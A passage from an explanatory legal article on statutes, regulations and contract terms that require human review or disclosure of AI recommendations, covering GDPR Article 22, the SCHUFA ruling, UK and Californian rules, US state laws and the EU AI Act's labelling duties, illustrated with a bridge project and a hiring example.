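# Human Review of AI Recommendations Before They Take Effect: Statutes, Public-Project Rules and Contract Terms

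## What a human-review requirement is and where it comes from

Public bodies and companies use artificial-intelligence systems to assess benefit claims, rank job applicants, approve credit and rework schedules on building sites. An AI recommendation is any output of such a system that a person or organisation may act on, such as a score, ranking, classification or proposed action. A human-review mandate is a binding rule that a person must examine the recommendation or the decision based on it. These mandates appear in data-protection law, state codes, government policies, professional standards and contracts. Some forbid anyone to act until the review is finished, while others only let the affected person request human review afterwards. Some related laws require disclosure that AI played a part, but no review.

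An example helps to distinguish these. A state agency is the public owner of a bridge project, meaning it commissions and pays for the work. Its contractor uses an AI tool that recommends a new work sequence, a design change and a reduced payment to a subcontractor. The question is who must review each recommendation before anyone acts on it.

The law may not require anyone to review the work sequence unless the contract gives the agency a say over the schedule. Jason Loring, a partner at the law firm Jones Walker, still advises that an experienced project manager should generally review a scheduling tool's output before the contractor moves resources or files notices. The design change falls under a much older duty in licensing law, which puts an engineer or architect in "responsible charge" of the work they seal. They must control that work personally, whatever software drew the first version.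 It is less clear whether a review statute covers the payment. The payment decision takes money from an identifiable business, which looks like the sort of harm such a statute should catch, but the tool belongs to a private contractor and some of these statutes cover only government decisions.

### The seven parts of a review duty

A review duty has seven parts, each of which the rule's drafter can specify or leave open. The reduced payment shows why each part matters.

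| Part | What it settles | On the bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The degree of AI influence, or the kind of decision, at which the duty begins | Does a proposal that the accounts office could ignore count, or only an automatic deduction? |
| Disclosure | Who learns that AI played a part | Does the subcontractor hear that software proposed the cut? |
| Reviewer | Who may do the review, with what training and powers | A contractor's manager, or an agency employee? |
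| Timing | Whether review comes before or after the recommendation takes effect | Before payday, or once the subcontractor objects? |
| Standard of review | How much the reviewer must do | Glance at the figure, or go back to the site records? |
| Record | What evidence of the review remains | A signature, or written reasons? |
| Sanction | What follows if nobody did the review | A fine, a void decision, a contract claim, or nothing? |

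Washington State's law on facial recognition is an early American example. Under the Revised Code of Washington's *Meaningful human review* (2020), a state or local agency that uses the technology to make decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on individuals must make those decisions "subject to meaningful human review". The law lists the fields these decisions cover, from housing and insurance to criminal justice, which makes the trigger fairly precise. The definitions in the Revised Code of Washington (2021) define the reviewer as one or more trained people with authority to alter the decision. But the review section sets no time for the review, and the definition's phrase "review or oversight" gives an agency little guidance on how thorough the review must be.

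There is a case for leaving the standard somewhat loose. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, bases the level of oversight on the risk in its checklist on human intervention (EDPS, 2026). High-risk processing needs formal and fail-safe oversight, while a lighter approach may be enough for other processing. In every case, the organisation should define and document what it does.

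### Three points at which a person can come in

Prior review is review that someone must finish before the recommendation takes effect. On the bridge, the agency's engineer compares the proposed work sequence with conditions on site and approves or rejects it, and until then the crews keep to the old plan. This review takes time for every recommendation, including the good ones, but it stops any mistake the engineer spots from reaching the site.

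Review on request begins after an adverse decision, when the person affected asks for reconsideration. The subcontractor receives the smaller payment and objects, and a manager rechecks the figures. The contractor spends effort only on disputed cases, but the subcontractor has to notice the problem, know of the right to review and manage without the money in the meantime. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, makes this objection to rights of human intervention generally, arguing that they put the burden on people the decision has already harmed, many of whom lack the means or knowledge to use them.

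System oversight is a duty to design and staff an AI system so that people can monitor, override or stop it. It does not require anyone to review every output. The contractor might appoint a trained employee to watch the tool's error rate and switch it off when it malfunctions, and that employee could do the job properly without ever seeing the recommendation to cut this subcontractor's payment. A company that has arranged system oversight has therefore not necessarily arranged for human intervention in individual decisions. European law contains both ideas. The law firm DLA Piper describes human oversight as a central requirement for high-risk systems under the EU AI Act, and human intervention in individual decisions as a long-standing safeguard of data-protection law.

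### "Human in the loop" and the words legislators choose

Human-review requirements are usually described as putting a "human in the loop", a phrase that obscures most of the differences between them. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) defines the human in the loop as an individual involved in a single, particular decision made together with an algorithm. Other writers also use "on the loop" for a person who supervises the process and "off the loop" for systems that nobody supervises. *Humans in the Loop* leaves effectiveness out of its definition because legislators often put a person into a process without making sure that the person can do anything useful there.

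They complain mainly that the law seldom states what the human is for. They list nine possible roles, including correcting errors, justifying decisions, protecting the dignity of the person affected, bearing accountability and slowing a process that would otherwise run too fast. The roles need different arrangements. A manager who is there to correct the subcontractor's payment needs the delivery records and time to read them, while one who is there to be accountable mainly needs to be named on the form. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) warns about blame, finding that these set-ups often fail for reasons outside the human's control. It also finds that UK and EU law concentrates on certain set-ups that may not achieve what legislators want.

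Green sorted 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and tool manuals by their central phrase. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen stress human discretion, including the power to make the final decision, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. More recent American bills use a wider range of terms. In *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age?*, Khan (2026) found "oversight", "significant oversight", "review", "meaningful review", "affirmative review", "involvement" and "intervention", often with little explanation of how they differ.

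The differences are real all the same. Applied to the payment cut, and without any further definition in the rule:

- A ban on relying solely on AI lets the contractor act once a person has contributed something. Courts may demand that the contribution be more than nominal, but the bare words do not.
- A rule that a human makes the final decision identifies who decides. It does not fix what that person must read first.
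- A duty of review means that somebody examines the recommendation. Whether the reviewer can change it depends on the rest of the text.
- A duty of oversight may mean supervising the tool and never opening this particular file.

A 2025 Virginia bill went through several of these wordings. The bill that reached the General Assembly covered AI tools in criminal justice and defined "human oversight" as a process in which a qualified decision-maker reviews and approves the tool's outputs. According to the Virginia Public Access Project's summary, *Artificial intelligence-based tool; definition, use of tool* (2025), the version the House of Delegates passed barred AI output from being the "sole basis" for a decision and required a person to make the final one. The text now in the Code of Virginia (2025) leaves decisions on matters such as sentencing and parole to the officer charged with making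 them and forbids any such decision "without the involvement of a human decision-maker". It specifies who decides but omits the express duty to review and approve each output. Khan counts it among the most minimal versions of the requirement.

Lean wording matters because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Green distinguishes two errors it causes. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system raised no alert, as when the bridge engineer overlooks a weak connection that the tool did not flag. In an error of commission, a person follows bad advice despite evidence against it, as when a manager approves the payment cut despite having a delivery note that shows the steel arrived on time. Experiments have found automation bias in experienced professionals too.

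This undermines the distinction between automated and human decisions that the "solely" rules depend on. According to the EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a decision is in effect automated if the operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it. Its example is a tool that Durham Constabulary, an English police force, deployed in 2017 to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers still made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the score.

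### Layers of authority

The same sentence about human review can bind very different people depending on where it stands. A statute binds those whom the legislature names in it. The Montana Code Annotated's *2-21-104. Required review* (2025), for instance, covers recommendations produced for a government entity or state officer, and may therefore miss a tool that the bridge contractor runs for itself. A regulation, in American usage, comes from an agency acting under a power that a statute grants, and it can bind private parties only as far as that power extends. (The EU uses the word differently: an EU regulation is itself legislation and applies directly, while an EU directive instructs member states to pass laws of their own.)

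Executive policy is an instruction from a government to its own departments, such as Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making. The 2021 version that Green quotes required federal agencies to have a human make the final decision where the likely impact was high or very high. An agency's contractor does not take on that duty automatically, so the agency has to put it in the contract.

Professional rules apply to the people and firms a professional body regulates, whatever project they work on. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) on Construction Projects* reports that a standard on responsible AI use has been mandatory for members and regulated firms of the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors since 9 March 2026. The standard requires them to keep AI risk registers. A chartered surveyor who values the bridge subcontractor's work would have to comply, but the contractor's scheduler, who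 is not affiliated with the institution, would not.

A contract binds its parties, so the agency needs a flow-down clause to reach the companies further down. This clause requires the contractor to impose the same duty on its subcontractors and suppliers. Public owners in the United States are well placed to include one because, as Chambers and Partners' *Construction Law 2026* (2026) notes, federal, state and local agencies often use their own contract forms for public works. The engineer who checks the design change may also owe separate duties under licensing law and the contract, and meeting one does not discharge the other.

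### From Article 15 to the state laws of 2025 and 2026

Djeffal (2020), in *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions*, traces the European requirement to a French law of 1978, passed after a scandal over SAFARI, a planned government database on citizens. Automated decisions were still largely in the future, but legislators feared a "flight from responsibility in the face of the computer". They prohibited public administrations and private actors from making fully automated decisions, and barred even decision-support systems from the courts.

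Article 15 of the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive introduced a softer version across Europe. It gave people a right not to be subject to a decision that had legal or other significant effects on them, if the decision rested solely on automated processing meant to evaluate personal aspects such as performance at work or creditworthiness. *Minding the machine* (Bygrave, 2000) points out that this was not a direct prohibition. A member state could comply by letting people object, and decisions could go ahead if nobody did. Even a successful objection only obliged the organisation to review its criteria critically, not to change them. In practice that is closer to review on request than to prior review. The right also protected individuals, so it would do little for the bridge subcontractor if the subcontractor is a company. A welder whose pay fell because of an automated performance score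 would have a better case.

Bygrave read "solely" to cover decisions formally ascribed to a person if nobody actively assessed the result before it became final. The European Commission had warned in 1992 that the machine's result has "an apparently objective and incontrovertible character" to which a human decision-maker may give too much weight. The word "solely" nevertheless remained in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*. Djeffal records that the European Parliament had wanted the profiling rules to cover decisions based "predominantly" on automated processing as well, but the final compromise left that out.

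American states legislated later and mostly sector by sector. Washington's facial-recognition law preceded a surge of state bills in 2025, when the Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* tracked 210 AI bills of all kinds. Kentucky passed a law that year on high-risk AI in government. On Khan's reading, whether it requires human review depends on the risk and the use. Montana and Virginia also enacted their review provisions in 2025. In 2026 Washington added a law requiring a physician to review any algorithmic decision that would deny a healthcare benefit.

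Some of the bills Khan surveyed require more than a person's involvement and specify what that person must do or be free to do. One in California would make an employer's reviewer compile independent evidence about a worker before acting on an algorithm's recommendation. Another, on critical infrastructure, would give workers "unimpeded authority" to override an AI model. An earlier draft of that bill also barred companies from using performance metrics that push workers to accept the model's recommendations, which addresses automation bias more directly than requiring another sign-off would.

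### The move into construction contracts

*Judgment Day on the Jobsite*, a client alert from the law firm Stites & Harbison, reports that a growing number of statutes and rules require disclosure of AI use, and that some require certain AI-driven recommendations to "undergo human review before implementation". It says contract terms and public project requirements increasingly incorporate these duties. The alert names no statute or project, and acknowledges that it draws largely on practitioner guidance and analogous authority rather than settled construction case law. It is useful evidence of what construction lawyers are watching for, but offers little help in establishing which law governs a particular project.

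Other lawyers have reported parts of the same trend. Beale & Co, a British construction law firm, reports clauses alluding to the EU AI Act in contracts under English law, such as restrictions on using "high-risk" AI without the client's permission, even though the UK has left the EU. Gunderson Dettmer's *2026 AI Laws Update* (2026) describes American state and city rules on automated decision tools that combine notice, record-keeping and human review, and that often require companies to allocate responsibility in their contracts with technology suppliers. Its examples come mostly from hiring. Lawyers writing in the trade magazine AWCI Construction Dimensions (2026), by contrast, say that most statutes, codes and construction contracts are still written on the assumption that only humans make decisions. Both can be true if the new clauses are appearing in recent contracts while older forms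 remain unchanged.

The parties to the bridge project can look for the clause that names the reviewer. According to Stites & Harbison, model clauses state which party must check AI output for errors, because this determines whose warranties cover any inaccuracies. If the tool misread an invoice when it recommended the reduced payment, that clause could determine whether the contractor bears the cost of the mistake.

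## How much AI influence triggers the duty

Suppose the bridge contractor's tool proposes the payment cut and a manager clicks "approve" without opening the file. If the governing law covers only decisions made "solely" by automated means, that click may be enough to exempt the payment cut. No one would then ask whether the manager was trained or kept a record. The trigger therefore settles many cases before the other parts of the duty apply.

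If a law covers only decisions made "solely" by automated means, a company can avoid it by having a competent person make each decision, as the drafters wanted. But it can also avoid the law by hiring someone to approve every recommendation without reviewing it, unless regulators and courts look at what that person did. The European Union, the United Kingdom and California all start from a version of "solely", and each has had to say how much human work is enough.

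### GDPR Article 22

Article 22 of the GDPR applies to decisions about individuals that are based solely on automated processing, including profiling (using personal data to evaluate someone). The decision must also have legal effects for the person or affect them in a similarly significant way. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) gives cancelling a contract and refusing a social benefit as examples of legal effects. "Similarly significant" is vaguer, but Recital 71, in the regulation's explanatory preamble, gives the examples of automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention.

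An organisation may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. It may use data about health, ethnicity and other special categories in these decisions only with explicit consent or on grounds of substantial public interest.

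Article 22 can lead to either prior review or review on request. Where no exception applies, a person must make the decision before it takes effect. Where the organisation can rely on a contract or consent, it may automate the decision, and a person reviews it if the individual asks.

The Dutch data-protection authority enforced the stricter version against Uber in August 2026. Uber's systems had automatically suspended drivers flagged for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and had permanently deactivated some whose ratings stayed low. The authority's deputy chair said, "These decisions should first have been reviewed by a human," according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). The case began with complaints by 171 French drivers and covered incidents between 2018 and 2022, according to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated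 decision-making*, a notice from the EDPB, the board of EU data-protection regulators. Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling.

The regulator found no human involvement in Uber's decisions, which made that case simple in one respect. Cases where a human contributes little are harder. The Article 29 Working Party, the EU regulators' group that preceded the board, addressed these in guidelines it adopted in 2017. Human involvement had to be meaningful and "not a token review", so a reviewer who approves every score does not take the decision out of Article 22. Regulators give this reading weight, but it comes from guidance, and the article itself uses only the word "solely".

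### When the score is the decision

The CJEU, the EU's highest court, first ruled on the scope of Article 22 of the GDPR in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), five years after the regulation took effect. The case is usually called SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved. SCHUFA calculated the probability that a person would meet their payment commitments, and a bank used the figure when deciding whether to lend. This left a gap in Article 22's coverage, because the agency could say it had refused nobody a loan and the bank could say its staff had made the decision.

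Two of the three conditions were easily met, according to Verfassungsblog (2023), a website on constitutional law. Refusing credit is the type of decision Article 22 covers, and SCHUFA produced its scores automatically. The remaining question was whether a score counts as a decision. The Court held that it does where a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person. It relied on the German court's description of the facts, in which a poor score led to a refusal "in almost all cases". Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* treats the presence of people at the bank as irrelevant because they followed the scores for almost every credit decision.

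The Court also ruled that people do not have to invoke Article 22 for it to protect them. According to *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, a note from the London law firm Bristows, the judgment treats the article as a prohibition in principle. This prohibition goes further than the 1995 directive, which a member state could satisfy by letting people object.

SCHUFA makes it harder to escape Article 22 by adding a reviewer, but the ruling depends heavily on its facts. A landlord who rejects every applicant below a certain score is close to those facts, while one who weighs the score against references and payslips, and regularly lets to people with poor scores, is far from them. The Court gave no percentage at which reliance becomes strong. It also left open whether SCHUFA's scoring was lawful. Michalsons, a law firm, notes that the case went back to the court in Wiesbaden to decide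 whether a German exemption allowed it.

The judgment suggests a practical test. An investigator can count how often the final decisions match the scores, without knowing what a reviewer was thinking. A high match rate is not conclusive, because a good tool and a careful reviewer will often agree, but it gives the organisation something to explain.

### The attempt to rewrite Article 22

The European Commission proposed loosening the article in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austria's Chamber of Labour in Brussels, said the plan would move away from the general ban and make automated decisions easier. The digital-rights network EDRi (2026) also objected that the Commission was abandoning a prohibition with limited exceptions.

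Member states were also unconvinced. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that their first draft compromise had dropped the change by March 2026. The explanatory note to the second text, published as the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), says that the April text keeps the prohibition and its limited exemptions but clarifies the contract exception in a recital. A company would not have to show that the decision could be taken only by automated means. Otherwise, a critic could answer nearly any claim of necessity by pointing out that the company could have employed someone to decide.

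These amendments are not yet law, so the 2016 wording of Article 22 still applies. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Talks between the institutions must wait until the European Parliament also has a position, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. In December, the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv reported that Parliament's negotiations had paused because its largest political group was split.

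### The United Kingdom's "meaningful human involvement"

Under section 80 of the UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision counts as solely automated when there was "no meaningful human involvement" in making it. EU regulators had supplied the qualification "meaningful" through guidance, and the UK has put it into statute. Section 80 replaces Article 22 of the UK's version of the GDPR with new Articles 22A to 22D, which came into effect on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new articles are not retroactive, so an applicant whom software rejected in January 2026 would still rely on the old Article 22.

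Parliament also made the consequences of falling within the definition much less serious. Organisations may now make significant decisions by machine if they provide safeguards, though strict limits remain for special category data. The legal blog Inside Privacy quotes the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, as describing this as a change from a prohibition to "a right of challenge with safeguards". An employer whose reviewer does nothing useful therefore breaks the law if it treats that reviewer as meaningful and so never offers the safeguards, but does not necessarily break it otherwise.

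The ICO put its draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), out for consultation on 31 March 2026. The law firm Wiggin notes that the draft interprets "decision" broadly, to mean a conclusion or outcome. On that reading, filtering someone out at the first stage of a process can be a decision in its own right, however carefully people handle the later stages. According to a commentary in the legal directory Chambers, employers must ensure that a person can influence the decision before it takes effect and has the authority to change it. Someone who only answers complaints afterwards would not meet that requirement.

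According to a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, the ICO spoke to more than 30 employers about automated recruitment and found that they often rely solely on the tools without effective human oversight. That is too few employers to show how common the problem is across the economy. But the regulator's draft impact assessment, ICO (2026), also cites evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently, and it gives uncertainty about the law's scope as one reason for new guidance.

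### California's three conditions

California's privacy regulator, the CPPA, began with a broad trigger and later narrowed it. In October 2024, its *Draft Text of Regulations* (2024) defined automated decision-making technology to include tools that "substantially facilitate" human decisions. A tool did so if a person used its output as "a key factor". The formal proposal in November, *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024), kept that definition.

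One commenter told the CPPA that this conflicted with the statute behind the rules. The commenter argued that "automated decisionmaking" was a term of art from European privacy law for decisions based solely on automated processing, and that the dictionary meaning of "automated" supported that reading. The final text moved closer to the commenter's position. It covers technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, and National Law Review explains that "substantially replaces" means that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. The agency finalised the regulations in July 2025, the state's Office of Administrative Law approved them that September, and businesses must comply with the duties on automated decisions from 1 January 2027.

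The regulations then define human involvement more exactly than the GDPR or the UK Act does. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, sets out three conditions, and the reviewer has to meet all of them:

- They must know how to "interpret and use" the output. A lending officer who sees a score of 62 has to understand what the number measures and what it leaves out.
- They must "review and analyze the output and any other relevant information". An officer who thinks hard about the score but opens nothing else fails this condition.
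- They must have authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis. A clerk who can only pass concerns to someone else does not qualify.

A business with a reviewer who meets these conditions falls outside the rules on automated decisions, under what National Law Review calls the "human involvement" exception. A business without one must give notice and access to information and, in most cases, offer either an opt-out or a human appeal. Review is therefore optional, and a business can choose whichever route it finds cheaper or more useful. This gives it a reason to pay for a real reviewer, but also a reason to overstate what an ordinary reviewer does.

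The rules are also limited to businesses that California's privacy statute covers, broadly those that have annual revenue above about $28 million, handle the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or earn most of their revenue from selling or sharing such information. The decision must also provide or deny something in finance, housing, education, employment or healthcare. The bridge subcontractor's reduced payment probably would not qualify.

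### One résumé-ranking tool under different wordings

Whether the duty applies depends heavily on how the rule is worded. For example, an employer receives 200 applications, and its software ranks the résumés. A manager interviews the top ten, hires one of them, and never opens the other 190 files.

The manager clearly exercised judgement over the hire, but not over the 190 individual rejections. She decided in advance how many people to interview, and the software determined which ones. The table applies each wording to those rejections, first as described and then with two changes to what the manager does. It ignores limits on which employers a law covers.

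| Wording | She opens only the top ten files | She also approves the 190 rejections unread | She reads all 200 résumés with the ranking beside her |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Solely", undefined | Covered | Arguably outside | Outside |
| "Solely", after SCHUFA and the EU guidelines | Covered | Covered | Outside, unless she still follows the ranking almost every time |
| UK: "no meaningful human involvement" | Covered | Covered | Outside if her reading could change the result |
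| California: no qualifying human involvement | Covered | Covered | Outside if she meets all three conditions |
| "Primarily" | Covered | Probably covered | Depends on the weight she gave the ranking |
| "Materially influence" | Covered | Covered | Covered if the ranking affected the outcome |
| "Could impact the rights" | Covered if losing the interview could affect a right | Same | Same |

The undefined "solely" invites token review more than the other wordings do. An employer can avoid the duty by having someone press a button to approve the AI's recommendations, which does nothing for the applicants. The European, British and Californian versions prevent this, but all three still give the employer a reason to make the manager's review look more substantial than it is. She might open each of the 200 résumés for five seconds, and the log would show that she had opened them all.

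A "primarily" standard, which is close to the "primarily relies" test in California's SB 947, depends on how much weight the AI's output carried in the decision. A manager's click to approve that output adds no human weight, so it should not help the employer. The standard is hard to apply when a manager reads everything and says the ranking counted for 40% of her judgement, because neither she nor anyone else can measure that share.

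The Colorado law that also takes effect on 1 January 2027 uses the test "materially influence", which requires the output to be more than a trivial factor and to affect the outcome. The tool would be covered even if the manager did an excellent job, because the ranking may have changed whom she noticed. The employer would therefore do better to show that the tool did something clerical, such as sorting files by date, than to add a reviewer.

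Wording such as "could impact the rights", from Montana's rule for government bodies, makes the manager's conduct irrelevant to whether the duty applies. The parties would argue instead about what counts as a right. Few applicants have a right to an interview, but all of them have a right not to suffer unlawful discrimination, and a ranking that marks down older candidates could affect that right. If the rule then requires a review, the employer may still use a token reviewer who does it carelessly, but the dispute will be over whether the employer complied with the duty, not whether the duty applied.

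A tool can also meet the trigger without requiring human review. Zweifel-Keegan notes that California does not require a business to offer an opt-out or an appeal when it uses a tool solely to assess applicants' ability to perform in a hiring decision, provided the tool works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. If this ranking tool qualifies for this exception, the 190 applicants could learn that software had ranked them and still have no right under these rules to ask a person to reconsider.

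### The case for a narrow trigger and the case for a broad one

Supporters of a narrow trigger start with cost. Under California's 2024 draft, a loan officer who treated a credit score as a key factor would have been using regulated technology, even if she had studied the whole file and often overruled the score. Her employer would have paid for compliance even though a competent person was already making the decision. If a law requires prior review of every output that might matter, staff will also have less time for the few that do, and automation bias gives reason to expect quick approvals. Automation also has benefits in recruitment, which the ICO acknowledged to employers, according to the law firm Dechert.

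They also argue that a test based on who makes the decision is clearer. An employer can tell before buying a tool whether a person will make the decision, but may not know how much the tool will influence that person until the person has worked with it for months.

The case for a broad trigger is that an AI recommendation can cause harm by influencing a decision, even if a person signs it off. The loan applicants in SCHUFA faced almost certain refusal after a poor score, and a bank employee's involvement would have changed little for them. Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* records that lawyers have long worried about the word "solely", and the ICO's findings on recruitment suggest that the worry was justified. A broad trigger also removes the incentive to stage a human review to avoid the duty, since the duty applies either way.

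The argument that "solely" is a clear standard is weaker than it first appears, because applying the word depends on what the human did. The EU's regulators and court, the UK Parliament and the California agency all had to add a further test, and each test requires evidence about a reviewer's knowledge, work or habits. "Materially influence" also requires evidence, but some of it is easier to collect. For example, an employer could have a second manager assess a sample of résumés without seeing the AI's ranking, then compare the two shortlists.

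The cost argument is stronger, but its strength depends on what the law requires once the duty is triggered. A wide trigger is workable in Colorado because it mainly leads to notices, explanations and rights after an adverse decision. The EU's Article 22 imposes a prohibition, which makes a narrower trigger easier to defend. A wide trigger combined with mandatory prior review would be expensive. In the hiring example, somebody would have to read the other 190 résumés before the employer could reject anyone.

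## Rules that require the use of AI to be disclosed

The employer would need only one line in the rejection email to tell the other 190 applicants that software had ranked them. That line wouldn't lead anyone to read their résumés, but applicants who saw it could give the rejection less weight, check whether the software had missed a qualification, or ask a person to look again. A disclosure duty gives people these options but leaves it to them to act. The recommendation takes effect with or without disclosure, so disclosure alone cannot stop a mistake.

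Disclosure is more useful to people who can check what the AI produced. The bridge subcontractor who learns that software proposed the payment cut can compare the figure with the delivery notes. A driver who reads a notice about the bridge's weight limit has nothing to check it against, and might ignore a correct limit because the notice is labelled as AI-written. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* gives a modest aim for telling people they are dealing with AI, which is to let them make informed decisions and "calibrate their trust".

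### Who receives the information, and when

Some rules require disclosure to the public, such as those on labelling government publications and news articles. Others require disclosure to the person affected, who may be a patient, a job applicant or, under the notice provision in California's SB 947, an employee. On public projects, bidders may have to disclose to the public owner any use of AI in their bids and deliverables.

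Some rules require disclosure only to a regulator. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1964*, a 2025 law on government technology, requires state agencies to give the state's Department of Information Resources an inventory of their AI systems. If a system makes or controls decisions about access to government services, the agency or its vendor must also assess the risks and give the department the assessment on request. The assessment is confidential, so a person who loses a benefit cannot use it to object. However, the department can compare systems across many agencies, while a single applicant cannot.

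The timing of a disclosure affects what the recipient can still do. Someone who learns about a chatbot before using it can telephone instead. A label on a finished text can affect how much the reader believes it. Disclosure after a decision mostly helps the person contest the outcome, as with the notices that Colorado will require after adverse decisions.

### Montana: published government material

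The Montana Code Annotated's *Required disclosures by government entities* (2025) requires a government entity or state officer that publishes AI-produced material to attach a disclosure unless "a human in an appropriate responsible position" has reviewed the material. The rule took effect on 1 October 2025, according to *Montana*, ungovr's online summary of the state's AI laws.

The Montana Legislature's *HB 178* (2025), which created the rule, requires the reviewer to be a state officer or public employee who has reasonable training in what AI systems can and cannot do, and who is in a position to modify or reject the particular use of the system. If the bridge agency publishes an AI-written notice of closure dates, it can leave off the label if a trained manager with power to withdraw the notice reviews it, but not if the only reviewer is an untrained web editor. The bill takes its definition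 of "public employee" from another part of the code, so an agency that wants a consultant to do the review would have to check that definition first.

Agencies can choose between labelling and human review only for published material. An agency that runs an AI chatbot on its website must disclose that fact, even if staff closely supervise the answers. Labelling a recommendation that could affect a person's rights does not exempt the agency from Montana's separate review rule. Peace officers investigating crimes do not have to make either disclosure if it could endanger someone, help a suspect flee or seriously jeopardise the investigation.

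### The European Union: text on matters of public interest

Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act reaches private publishers as well as public bodies, but it covers a narrower range of text. The deployer must label AI-generated or AI-manipulated text that it publishes to inform the public on matters of public interest. In its July guidelines, the European Commission (2026) breaks this into three tests:

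- The text must be available to a fairly large and open-ended group of unrelated readers. Internal company documents and professional correspondence fall outside.
- It must aim to communicate knowledge, opinions or facts.
- Its subject must merit public debate or scrutiny. Public services, health, consumer safety and the environment all qualify.

An AI summary of a reporter's article about a town council meets these tests, even though a person wrote the article, but a consultant's AI-edited advice to a client on regulatory compliance does not. On a European bridge project, a public statement about load tests would probably need a label, while the contractor's progress report to the owner would not.

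The label is not required if a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing the text and the text has undergone human review or editorial control. The Commission defines human review as deliberate examination of the substance by someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgement, with fact-checking as the minimum. Editorial control means that a responsible editor has and uses the authority to approve, alter or reject the text on substantive grounds. A spell-check does not count, nor does an editorial policy that nobody applied to the text.

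If an AI tool rewrites part of an article after an editor has approved it, the earlier review no longer supports the exception, and the publisher must review the new version or label it. Whoever holds editorial responsibility must also have ultimate legal responsibility for the publication, and readers should be able to find that person's or organisation's contact details easily.

Human review removes the disclosure requirement only for text. A deepfake, meaning AI-made images, audio or video that could pass for a real person, place or event, still needs disclosure after an editor has checked it, although the disclosure can be less obtrusive in artistic and satirical works.

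Article 50 began to apply on 2 August 2026. An amending regulation, described by the law firm COBALT, entered into force on 27 July and gave some developers until 2 December 2026 to comply with Article 50(2), which requires them to put machine-readable marks such as watermarks in their systems' output. The extra time covered only generative systems already on the market before 2 August. Newer ones had to comply from that date, as the law firm Lewis Silkin notes. The extension did not apply to the labels that publishers must give their readers. For text, the relevant date is the date of publication, so an article that AI wrote in July and a website published unreviewed in September needs a label.

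### California: AI-written messages to patients

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 3030* (2024) protects a narrower group. It applies when a health facility, clinic or doctor's office uses generative AI to produce messages about a patient's health. It does not cover appointment reminders or bills. The law has applied since 1 January 2025, according to *State Member Board Briefs* (2025), a digest for medical regulators.

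Each message must carry a disclaimer that generative AI produced it. The disclaimer must appear at the beginning of a letter or email, stay on screen throughout an online chat, and play at the start and end of an audio message. The message must also explain clearly how the patient can contact a human, who may be a clinician, an employee or another appropriate person.

Neither requirement applies if a licensed or certified healthcare provider, not necessarily the patient's own doctor, has "read and reviewed" the message. The exemption therefore removes both the disclosure and the instructions for reaching a person. The patient may never learn of the AI's role from another source, because the state's Medical Practice Act does not require doctors to notify patients that they use AI, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026).

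The statute does not state when the review must happen. Morgan Lewis interprets it as requiring review before the message goes out (*California Law Requiring Disclaimers by Healthcare Providers Using GenAI Will Affect Providers*, 2024). That must be right in practice, since the clinic has to decide whether to include the disclaimer before sending the message. The Medical Board of California (2024) described a June amendment that exempted written communications, but the enacted exemption covers any communication, and it is hard to see how a nurse could read and review a live AI phone call before the patient hears it.

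### Texas: disclosure that review does not remove

Under Texas's 2025 AI law, HB 149, a government agency that provides an AI system intended to interact with consumers must tell each consumer, before or at the time of the interaction, that they are interacting with AI (Texas Legislature, *Business and Commerce Code*). The duty took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies even where the use of AI would be obvious, and human review does not remove it. A healthcare provider that uses AI in a treatment must also give the disclosure by the first day of that treatment, except in an emergency.

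The disclosure must be conspicuous and in plain language, but an agency may provide it through a link to another page, which many people will not open. Only the attorney general can bring a case, and an agency can avoid one by fixing the problem within 60 days of a notice and documenting the fix. The duty applies only when people interact with AI, so this section would not require an agency to label an AI-written leaflet that no one had reviewed.

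SB 1964 overlaps with HB 149 but is not quite consistent with it. SB 1964 waives disclosure by state agencies where a reasonable person would know they were interacting with AI, but an agency that relied on the waiver could still violate HB 149. SB 1964 also requires a standard notice on websites and applications when a system is public-facing or is a "controlling factor" in a decision about access to a government service. An output is a controlling factor if staff use it without meaningful consideration or if it is "capable of altering the outcome", so an agency could add a careful reviewer and still have to post the notice. In May 2026 the state was still working on notice templates, according to GovTech's *DIR Advances Statewide Artificial Intelligence Governance Work*.

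### When a skim is cheaper than a label

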